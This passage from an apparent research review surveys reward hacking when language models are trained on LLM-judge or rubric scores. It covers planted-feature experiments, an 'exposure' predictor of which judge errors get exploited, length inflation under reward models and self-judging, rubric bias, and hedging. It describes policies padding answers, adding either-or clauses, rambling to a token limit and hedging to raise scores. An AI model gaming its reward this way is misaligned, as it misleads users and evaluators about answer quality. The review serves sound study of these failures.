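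However, the pattern rests on only six runs, and the paper's additional tests weaken it. The researchers repeated two runs (the layout on VerInstruct and the particular words on HealthBench) with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. They calculated each odds ratio over the first 30 steps and again over the first 60. In five of the six resulting comparisons, the layout had a higher odds ratio than the words but took longer to become common.

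The layout may have been slow because it was hard to write. Exploitability, the other half of the explanation, is how fast a feature spreads once the policy has found it, and it depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the particular words every time, warm phrases in 98.7% of attempts, self-praise in 95% and the layout in only 66%. The layout also spread far more slowly than the others after its onset, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

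A larger bonus brought the onset forward. For the particular words on HealthBench, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. The bonus more than tripled, but the onset came only about twice as early, which is consistent with GRPO's division offsetting part of the increase.

The three-part layout never led to hacking on HealthBench, and blessing phrases never did on VerInstruct, although warm closings spread faster than any other feature in medical conversations. The suspected reason hacking did not appear in those two cases is that the features were rare. The odds ratio doesn't capture rarity because it measures whether a feature accompanies good answers, not how often it occurs.

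### Predicting which of a judge's errors a policy will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, make frequency the centre of their explanation. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy writes it and the judge credits it. They therefore multiply how often the policy produces the pattern before training by how often the judge accepts it, and call the product exposure:

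$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

A pattern earns about $Npf$ undeserved rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers in the step, $p$ is the share of them that show the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about three such rewards. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about one. The first pattern should become dominant, although the judge is far more vulnerable to the second.

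Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. Seven judges compared the policy's answers with reference answers, and a program checked the verdicts, so the results are again based on known correct answers. The 14 patterns were ways of seeming correct without solving the problem. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, hardly ever wrote them by itself, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in different proportions before reinforcement learning began.

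The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the judge's most frequent error in only 6 of those runs, and the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. No pattern that earned fewer than about two rewards per step at the start took hold in these runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time a pattern took to take hold.

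Exposure did not predict what happened after the first pattern took over. In some runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. When the judge accepts about a fifth of the answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of nearly 2, compared with around 0.7 when it accepts about two thirds. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore affects training much more on problems the policy rarely solves correctly. The hard and easy problems also came from a different mix of sources, which could explain some of the contrast.

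The explanations based on exposure and on good answers are compatible. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no pattern accompanied a correct solution, so the patterns could differ only in their frequency and the credit the judge gave them. A style can accompany both good and bad answers, so frequency, the judge's credit and the quality of the answers all matter for style.

### What this predicts for length and caveats

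CHERRL contained no planted bonus for length, so the following is a prediction. Length should be very easy for the policy to discover, because every group already contains longer and shorter answers. Early in training, longer answers are often better because they cover more of what the prompt asks for, and a rubric of presence-based criteria strengthens that link. Exploitability should also be high, since almost any model can write another paragraph. In the terms of Lyu and colleagues, length would earn a little extra credit very often, whereas their patterns earned full credit but only rarely.

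The same link makes the hacking harder to recognise. Self-praise raised the reward while quality fell, but added length may raise both until there is nothing useful left to add. After that, extra words would raise the reward without improving quality.

For caveats, the prediction depends on the subject and the judge. Good answers in medical conversations often tell the reader when to see a doctor, so an easily written general warning would accompany good answers. On HealthBench, the features that spread fastest were warm closings and a set of stock closing phrases, which are the closest these experiments come to a stock disclaimer. However, each earned a planted bonus of 0.5, and a real judge may give a caveat no credit. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. On a mathematics problem, where doubt is more likely to accompany a wrong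 answer, a policy trained on such scores should learn to hedge less.

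## Where has growing length been documented, and did quality grow with it?

Researchers have documented longer answers after training with reward models, a model's judgments of its own answers, or rubrics. Whether the answers also improved is harder to establish, because most of the studies measured quality with another language model, which may share the training judge's preference for length, and the few that asked people to judge it used small samples.

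### Reward models in 2023

By 2020, researchers had noticed that policies wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but most treated this as a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether length explained the improvement from this training. They trained Llama-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using a separate reward model for each of three datasets. The preferences in WebGPT came from people comparing long answers to general questions, and those in Stack came from votes by users of technical forums. In RLCD, a language model had written both answers in each pair, with instructions designed to make one worse, so nobody had to compare them.

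To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges, such as 100 to 120 tokens, and compared each group's average reward before and after training. If the average doesn't rise in any group, the whole gain in reward comes from writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | Win rate after training on the reward model | Win rate after training on length alone |
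|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the starting model and come from 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. Singhal and colleagues warn that these annotators may also favour longer answers.

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough figure because training lengthened the answers so much that few length groups contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain that remained at equal length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still explained most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to gain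 by writing more.

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever their content. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on the reward models. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged only 118 tokens. The policy trained on the reward model averaged 230 and scored two percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of 500 prompts.

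Length alone can't explain these win rates, though. Singhal and colleagues also took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy, but they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy wrote 163 tokens on RLCD instead of 98, and its win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Some of the added length therefore seems to have improved the answers, at least according to the simulated annotators.

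Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, also used human annotators. They trained reward models on human preferences from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, then used them to train three policies. The average answer length grew from 513 to 689 for one policy, Alpaca, but only from 468 to 503 and from 502 to 513 for the other two. The paper gives no unit, but these are probably characters, because answers were limited to 512 tokens. The same preference data can therefore lead to very different growth, depending on the starting model and the reward model built from it.

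Shen and colleagues then trained Alpaca with a reward model designed to ignore length. Its answers had an average length of 586, about 15% shorter than those of the ordinary policy. Human annotators preferred the new policy's answers, giving them a 57% win rate with ties counted as half a win, and GPT-4 gave them 60%. So some of the length that the ordinary reward model encouraged was of no use to these readers. But the two reward models may have differed in other ways, and the annotators compared only a limited number of answers.

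On a summarisation task, greater length came with lower quality. The policy's summaries averaged 51 in length when it was trained with a KL penalty and 220 when it was trained without one. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty in 58% of comparisons.

Longer answers are sometimes better. In the study by Lee and colleagues, human evaluators still preferred the longer summaries after a correction for length.

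### Models that judge their own answers

A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy changes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge, so the judge changed too. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of judging. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best answer with the worst.

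They trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The first training run used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

| Model | Average answer length | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench score out of 10 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Factual questions (Natural Questions) |
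|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-judging | 1,092 | 9.9% | 6.78 | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 7.01 | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 7.25 | 57.7% | 31.9% |

The paper gives no unit for length. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and its ratings rose in both rounds. The two tests on the right have known answers, so a judge's taste in prose doesn't affect the scores, which fell slightly on both. On a third such test, MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, the score stayed at about 69%. Yuan and colleagues had expected scores to stay roughly level, because their training prompts had little to do with these tests. They conclude that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better. The win rate could have risen because the model explained that knowledge more fully or because GPT-4 favoured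 longer answers, and these scores don't show which.

The scoring instructions may have contributed to the growth. The model awarded points one at a time, first for relevance, then for covering the question. An answer could earn four of the five points even if it was slightly wordy, and only the fifth required it to contain nothing extraneous. These instructions would often have justified scoring a thorough but padded answer above a brief one.

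The method for deciding when to stop training may also have added pressure towards length. During each round, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop. If Claude 2 also favoured longer answers, the researchers would have tended to select copies that wrote more.

Three of the paper's authors compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. After each round of training, the model won by a wider margin against a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. This is the best evidence that quality rose, but the sample is small and the comparison did not correct for length. Yuan and colleagues say the link between length and estimated quality in their results needs more study, and leave open whether reward hacking could occur.

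The model also became a more accurate judge: its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% of pairs before self-judging to 81.7% after two rounds. Its answers more than doubled in length over the same period, so better overall agreement with people did not prevent the growth.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeated preference training over several rounds, using a separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to choose the preferred answers. Length depended heavily on whether training controlled it. Without a length penalty, the policy's average answer length reached 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times GPT-4's average. The win rate also rose rapidly, but the length-controlled win rate was far lower. The paper describes the long answers as containing meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

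*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated self-judging but controlled length, partly by dropping pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Over four rounds, the average length fell from 1,576 to 1,539, while the MT-Bench score rose from 7.91 to 8.03, so self-judging need not make answers longer. The 0.12-point gain was much smaller than the 0.47 points that Yuan and colleagues reported over two rounds. But the starting score was more than a point higher, so the difference does not show how much of the earlier gain came from length. *SERL* (2025), a more recent self-judging method, included a length control from the start, giving shorter winning answers more reward.

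### Replies in everyday conversation

The sharpest disagreement between a training judge and human readers comes from Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset, and used the same small model as the judge. The judge compared each generated line with the real one, giving up to one point for a similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information in the real line. In one version of the experiment, the model being trained wrote out its reasoning before replying, and in the other it replied directly.

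The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 with reasoning and 1.4 without. Two human annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. The model's win rate was 36.5% before training, but neither version won any comparisons after training on the judge's scores.

The researchers also measured, without a judge, how well each model predicted the real lines, using the average log-probability it assigned to them (closer to zero is better). This fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 without reasoning and −10.2 with reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on real conversations raised it to −1.72, and that model's win rate with the annotators was 47.25%. The same small model could therefore learn the task, so the failure came from the reward.

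The policies trained on the judge's scores wrote overlong replies, reaffirmed details that the other speaker had just given and asked unnecessary questions. Some replies repeated earlier lines word for word or listed several possible responses in brackets. The completeness score is probably the reason, since a reply that covers several possibilities is more likely to include the information in the real line, and the score gives the policy no reason to leave anything out.

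Gandhi and colleagues prevented some of the simpler tricks by filtering the replies. They also added a reward based on length, but the policy then learned other hacks. The paper does not describe these hacks or give average lengths, so the size of the growth is unknown.

Two features of the experiment make it an extreme case. People keep their replies short in small talk, so padding that a reader might tolerate in medical advice ruins a line of dialogue. The judge was also weak, and the evidence that its scores matched human ratings was indirect. The researchers chose it partly because its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which in turn correlated above 0.5 with human ratings of 50 examples. If both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between the small judge's scores and the human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

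### Better by the rubric, worse overall

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI provide the most detailed case, because they had the same models judge answers with and without the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts. The training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of medical criteria. During training, Qwen's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

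When the panel applied the rubrics, it preferred the trained model to the base model (the policy before training) on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the base model on 78.4%. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

Errors by the training judge are unlikely to explain this, because the panel, which took no part in training, also found that the trained model's answers met more of the criteria. The panel's verdict changed when it assessed each answer as a whole instead of counting criteria.

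In the rubric-free comparison, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings on the medical prompts. The last column shows the change when the researchers tested the same model on HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
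| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three panel members rated the trained model more complete but worse overall. Their average overall ratings fell by 0.74 to 1.39 points.

On HealthBench, the answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and comparisons with and without the rubric disagreed less often. Excluding ties, the trained model won on 68% of prompts with the rubric and 43% without it. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That could explain a smaller gain in the rubric score, but not a smaller fall in the rubric-free ratings, because the policy had not trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them.

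The smaller growth in length is a likelier explanation. A science run with the same training judge is consistent with this. Its answers grew to 1.6 times their original length, and GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 0.31 points, compared with 0.95 in the medical run. However, these are only a few results, and they come from different sets of prompts.

The rubric-free comparison was not neutral about style either. The panel had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it describes the pattern in dispute, and a panel without that instruction might have preferred the base model less often. Mahmoud and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so the position of the answers is unlikely to explain the preference.

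The finding that the trained model's answers were worse overall rests on the judgment of a panel of three language models, and no people made that comparison. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. That check supports the finding that the trained model met more of the rubric, but it does not directly support the finding about overall quality.

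### Why would a rubric favour longer answers?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what the rubrics leave out. A language model sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which require an answer to include something, held 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which require it to be free of errors or to leave something out, held 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead or go off topic.

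During training, the share of presence-based weight that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each change by the weight of its category shows how little the fall mattered to the reward:

$$0.902 \times 14.9 \approx 13.4 \qquad\qquad 0.086 \times (-2.0) \approx -0.2$$

The policy gained about 13.4 points out of 100 from the presence-based items and lost 0.2 on the absence-based items. Even if it had failed every absence-based item, it would have lost only about 4.4 points. A policy trained on this reward can therefore raise its score by including a few more of the listed facts, even if it also adds many errors and digressions.

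More than half of the weight in the 90.2% figure belonged to items that require a specific statement, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. An answer can meet such an item only by giving that fact, so empty words could not earn nine tenths of the reward. After training, the policy earned 33.7% of the weight of these items, up from 21.1%, so its answers contained more of the information that the rubric writers wanted. But the items carry no penalty for false or irrelevant statements elsewhere in the answer.

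A response can more easily earn the rest of the presence-based weight by padding. Items that ask for a list, such as three symptoms, made up 17.9% of the total weight. Items on style and communication made up 11.3%, disclaimers 8.4% and mentions of a topic 3.3%.

The presence-based weight earned per thousand characters of an average answer also fell, from about 13 percentage points before training to about 7 after. The trained policy's answers still missed more than half of the presence-based weight, so it had not run out of useful material to add. By the panel's ratings, overall quality had fallen while the answers were still far from complete.

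To test the link with length, the researchers followed the same prompts through eight stages of training. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, because difficult prompts tend to produce both lower rubric scores and more errors, which would hide the effect of training. At stages when the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers were usually longer (a correlation of +0.53) and contained more factual claims (+0.44). The number of absence-based criteria it met had almost no correlation with either.

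The number of incorrect claims also rose during training and had a correlation of +0.20 with presence-based criteria. But the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong, had almost no correlation with those criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims, and that each claim was about as reliable as before.

This also affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The panel rated answers by their number of errors, with a 5 meaning one or two incorrect claims and a 3 meaning three or four. An answer twice as long with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. The fall from 4.85 to 4.00 means roughly one more incorrect claim per answer. That is still worse for someone looking for medical advice, who will see more false statements and have no way to tell which they are.

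These links are correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not retrain with different weights on the rubric items to test whether the imbalance caused the growth in length. They also trained only one policy in each setting, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies by chance between runs.

### Rubrics in commercial models

Shan and Shao list "verbosity exploitation" among the types of reward hacking in rubric-based training. They describe it as pursuing completeness with long answers of little substance. They present this category as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

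Companies use similar rewards to train models for the public. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as models whose technical reports describe using rubric-like criteria to train the model or prepare data. DeepSeek reports using rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's criteria for conversation include expressiveness, creativity and coherence.

Shan and Shao add that companies often document these practices only in part. A list of criteria is not enough to estimate how much longer a model's answers became during training. That would require average lengths from before and after training. Determining whether quality also grew would require a comparison by people or by a judge that was not used in the training.

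## Do models trained on judges' scores hedge more?

Training on a judge's scores can make a policy hedge more or less, depending on the kind of hedging and what the judge rewards. There is much less evidence on hedging than on length. Several studies measured average answer length before and after training, but the closest equivalent for hedging, a study of image captions, reports hedging rates only after training. Most of the other evidence shows which wording earns a higher score, not what policies wrote after training.

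### Four kinds of hedging

Hedging is wording that weakens or widens a claim. Suppose a driver writes that the car clicks but won't start, and that its lights are dim. The likeliest cause is a flat battery. These invented answers each hedge in a different way:

| Kind of hedging | Example | Why it might raise a score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty marker | "Perhaps it might be the battery." | The judge may credit modesty |
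| Stock disclaimer | "Always consult a qualified mechanic." | A rubric may ask for it |
| Either-or answer | "It is the battery, the starter motor, the alternator or the ignition switch." | One of the possibilities is probably right |
| Vague generality | "Many factors can affect whether a car starts." | It is hard to prove false |

A good answer may still express doubt. A driver who reads "The dim lights point to a flat battery, but if a jump start doesn't help, suspect the starter motor" learns which cause is more likely and how to check. This is calibrated uncertainty, in which the doubt expressed matches the chance of being wrong. If a model says "probably" in 100 answers and about 75 of them are right, the word is informative.

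Hedging words are also a poor guide to how careful an answer is. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used a language model to write pairs of sound and harmful advice for an experiment on reward models. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure, with a fever. The harmful answer has more uncertainty markers than the sound one. It says that there is "usually no need" to rush to the emergency department and that a visit "tends to be unnecessary", while the sound answer says plainly that the child must see a medical professional that day.

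### Many judges mark down "perhaps"

If judges give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty, a model trained on those scores should learn to leave such expressions out. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on a benchmark called EMBER. The benchmark was built from 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, which people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to the answers, choosing each phrase about as often as language models use it, and human annotators corrected any unnatural wording. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the altered answer, and decided whether the altered one was correct.

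In a second test, judges had to pick the correct answer from each of 823 pairs, which contained one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the answers. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer, with and without an uncertainty marker. The single answers are GPT-4's.

| Judge | Single answer, plain | Single answer, with marker | Pair, both plain | Pair, marker on the correct answer |
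|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The figures fell in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the markers did not change the facts. GPT-4o lost 19 points on single answers and 5 on pairs, while Llama 3 70B lost 3 points on single answers and 16.5 on pairs. On correct answers from Bing's chatbot, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points. Sensitivity to markers therefore depends on the judge, the task and the answers.

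The wording of the markers may explain some of the fall. One of them, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", sounds like the start of a refusal, and a judge that must label answers correct or incorrect might treat it as one.

GPT-4o also accepted fewer of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they had a marker (11.4%) than when they were plain (17.9%). A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to drop markers even where its doubt was justified, because admitting doubt lowers its expected reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

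The researchers also tested whether the effect could reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding uncertainty markers to GPT-4o's answers only cut its win rate to 22.8%. The fall would probably have been smaller with a less sensitive judge. In the test on pairs, Llama 3 70B lost more than three times as many points as GPT-4o did as a judge. A model that hedged only when it was unsure would also lose less than one that hedged throughout.

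People did not react in this way. Nine annotators marked 100 of the answers against the reference answers. Three saw plain versions, three saw versions with uncertainty markers, and three saw versions with phrases such as "very confidently". They were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% accurate on those with uncertainty markers. So people can separate doubt from error when they have a reference answer to check against. This doesn't show that readers enjoy hedged answers or find them useful.

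All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The larger judges in the study generally changed their verdicts less often, which suggests that the effect might shrink as models improve, but the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Neither result shows how the newest prompted judges behave. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the effect in some of EMBER's tests but did not remove it.

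### Disclaimers pay when a rubric asks for them

A stock disclaimer can earn reward directly if a rubric has an item for it, as some of the mostly presence-based rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues did. A model can satisfy such an item with one sentence and often reuse that sentence for other prompts.

A lenient judge may also accept a stock disclaimer for an item that requires something more specific. In the earlier example of a child's fever, Answer C earned 0.49 because it gave the right dose but did not name the signs that a child needs a doctor. If it added "consult a doctor if you are concerned" and the judge accepted this as naming the signs, its reward would rise to 0.74, even though the parent still would not know which signs to look for.

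The incentive to hedge could extend to more prompts when the same criteria apply to all of them. Shan and Shao distinguish rubrics written for a single prompt from fixed sets of principles, such as those in Constitutional AI, an early method of training a model on feedback from a language model. A rubric for one prompt can require a referral only where the reader needs one. Under a fixed principle that favours caution, a judge might give credit for a disclaimer on any subject, so training would not teach the policy when to leave it out.

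Warm closings and stock closing phrases spread rapidly when Wang, Hao and colleagues planted a bonus for them. This is the best evidence that a policy can learn stock sentences quickly, though it is indirect.

A reward model could learn to favour disclaimers from preference data, even without a rubric. If the better answer in most medical pairs includes advice to see a doctor, the model may learn to reward that advice regardless of the rest of the answer. Puri and Prakash guarded against this when they generated their pairs. They instructed the language model that wrote the sound answers not to fall back on "see a doctor" where a direct answer was safe. They also varied the amount of hedging independently of whether the advice was sound or harmful.

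Puri and Prakash's main result suggests that a preference for disclaimers could spread between subjects. They fine-tuned a widely used open reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. Before fine-tuning, the reward model never scored the harmful answer higher in their test pairs. Afterwards it did so in 86% of pairs on seven other subjects, including law, sport and home repairs. A language model wrote both the advice and the test pairs, so the result doesn't rest on human preferences. The experiment also tested harmful advice, and a preference for disclaimers might spread less easily. If it did spread, a reward model trained on medical data could start to reward "consult a professional" in an answer about a car.

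### Either-or answers in search and conversation

The clearest report of a policy learning to hedge comes from a video search engine. The policy's reward came from a relevance model, which scores how well a video matches a query, rather than from an LLM judge. In *CoRe*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the policy, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to rewrite users' search queries based on the last video they had watched. For example, if someone watches a clip about big cats and then searches for "jaguar", the policy might rewrite the query as "jaguar animal hunting".

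The reward depended on how well the rewritten query matched three groups of videos:

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \times \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is the average relevance score for videos that users tended to click, $S_{\text{neg}}$ for videos that they saw but tended to ignore, and $S_{\text{rand}}$ for videos chosen at random. A good rewrite raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ without raising $S_{\text{neg}}$ or $S_{\text{rand}}$.

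During a pilot, the policy began adding clauses that named several things the user might want, as in "jaguar animal hunting or jaguar car review". The relevance model gave slightly higher scores when a query and a video shared more words. The clicked videos usually covered more topics than the ignored ones, so the extra words raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and left $S_{\text{neg}}$ almost unchanged. By the formula, a 5% rise in $S_{\text{pos}}$ alone increases the reward by 5.8%.

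The policy also exploited a length limit. The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, so the policy lost no reward by rambling until it reached the limit. Wen and colleagues added a small penalty for rewrites that were longer than 25 tokens or that hit the limit. A rewrite that did both lost about 3% of its reward.

They then trained two versions of the policy on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The average rewrite was 27.6 tokens long without the penalty and 22.9 with it, and the share that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. However, $S_{\text{pos}}$ rose from 0.374 to 0.394. If naming several intents was a good way to raise $S_{\text{pos}}$, discouraging it should have lowered the score. The rise could be chance, since each version was trained only once.

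Wen and colleagues found the either-or clauses by inspecting the rewrites, and they report the rewrites' lengths but not the number of these clauses. The rewritten query also goes to a search engine instead of a reader, so nobody has to work out which possibility is meant.

Something similar happened with an LLM judge in the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, where some replies listed several possible responses in brackets. Human annotators never preferred the trained policy's replies to the real lines, so this is stronger evidence of harm than the search example. However, the replies had other faults, and the researchers did not count these lists.

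### When a judge counts errors, vagueness can pay

The difficulty of proving a vague statement false may explain why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured broad answers. It also gives a policy an incentive to be vague when a judge counts errors. Suppose a policy has to describe a car in a photograph. It is 70% sure that the car is red and 25% sure that it is orange, and the photograph shows the colour clearly. The table gives the average number of errors that the judge would record for three descriptions:

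| What the judge counts as an error | "A red car" | "A red or orange car" | "A car" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | "A car" |
| False statements and omissions | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | "A red or orange car" |
| False statements and hedges | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | "A car" |
| False statements, omissions and hedges | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | "A red car" |

The policy has the same knowledge in every row, but it names a single colour only if the judge counts hedges and omissions as well as false statements.

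*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward designed with this problem in mind. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that processes images and text, to write detailed captions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. For each image, the judge compared the policy's caption with a reference caption that Gemini 3 Pro had also written. It listed the differences, checked each one against the image and recorded any errors in either caption. One version of the reward was

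$$R = 1 - \frac{E}{W D}$$

where $D$ is the number of differences, $E$ is the total weight of the policy's errors and $W$ is the weight of the most serious kind of error. If the judge finds ten differences and the policy has made two of the most serious errors, with a weight of 1.6 each, the reward is 1 − 3.2/16, or 0.8.

The researchers tried to stop the policy from hedging its way to a high score. They told the judge to treat "A or B" and "possibly A" as errors whenever the image clearly showed the answer. A caption with no recorded differences earned a neutral reward instead of a perfect one, so that saying almost nothing would not pay. They also reduced the reward of captions with many ambiguous phrases:

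$$R_{\text{new}} = R \times e^{-0.1 \times \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption may have two. If it has seven, the five extra phrases cut its reward by 39%.

A program counts phrases from a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "seems", "around" and "hard to tell". The judge's instructions permit doubt when the image is unclear, but the program counts these phrases whether or not the doubt is justified. Once a caption exceeds the allowed number, the penalty applies to calibrated uncertainty as well as to evasive wording.

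The paper describes hedging as a common form of reward hacking, but its measurements don't show that training increased it. An appendix reports 1.75 ambiguous phrases per 100 words in a policy trained without the phrase penalty and 0.89 in one trained with it. It gives no figure for the model before reinforcement learning, so 1.75 could be a rise, a fall or no change. The comparison does show that the penalty reduced hedging, and that without it many hedges remained even though the judge was told to mark them as errors.

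The penalty had little effect on other errors. On 160 test images, false claims per caption fell from 1.60 to 1.52 with the penalty, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. If the extra hedges had been hiding many false claims, removing them should have raised the number of false claims. Gemini 3 Pro made these counts too, using human-written captions as a guide, so the policy's training judge was also its evaluator. Three human experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87%.

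The researchers also trained policies on a single overall score from 0 to 10, which made them cautious in another way. Their captions grew much shorter, with fewer false claims but more missing facts. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption to reveal what the policy had left out. On a public captioning benchmark, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 37.0 with a reference caption and 31.1 without one.

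The judge's instructions help to explain this. The judge was told to look for good coverage, but also to penalise false claims more than omissions, to penalise strategic hedging and not to reward length for its own sake. Leaving out a doubtful detail was therefore often safer than stating it or hedging. This means a policy trained on a judge's scores can become briefer, the opposite of what happened with the medical rubrics in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

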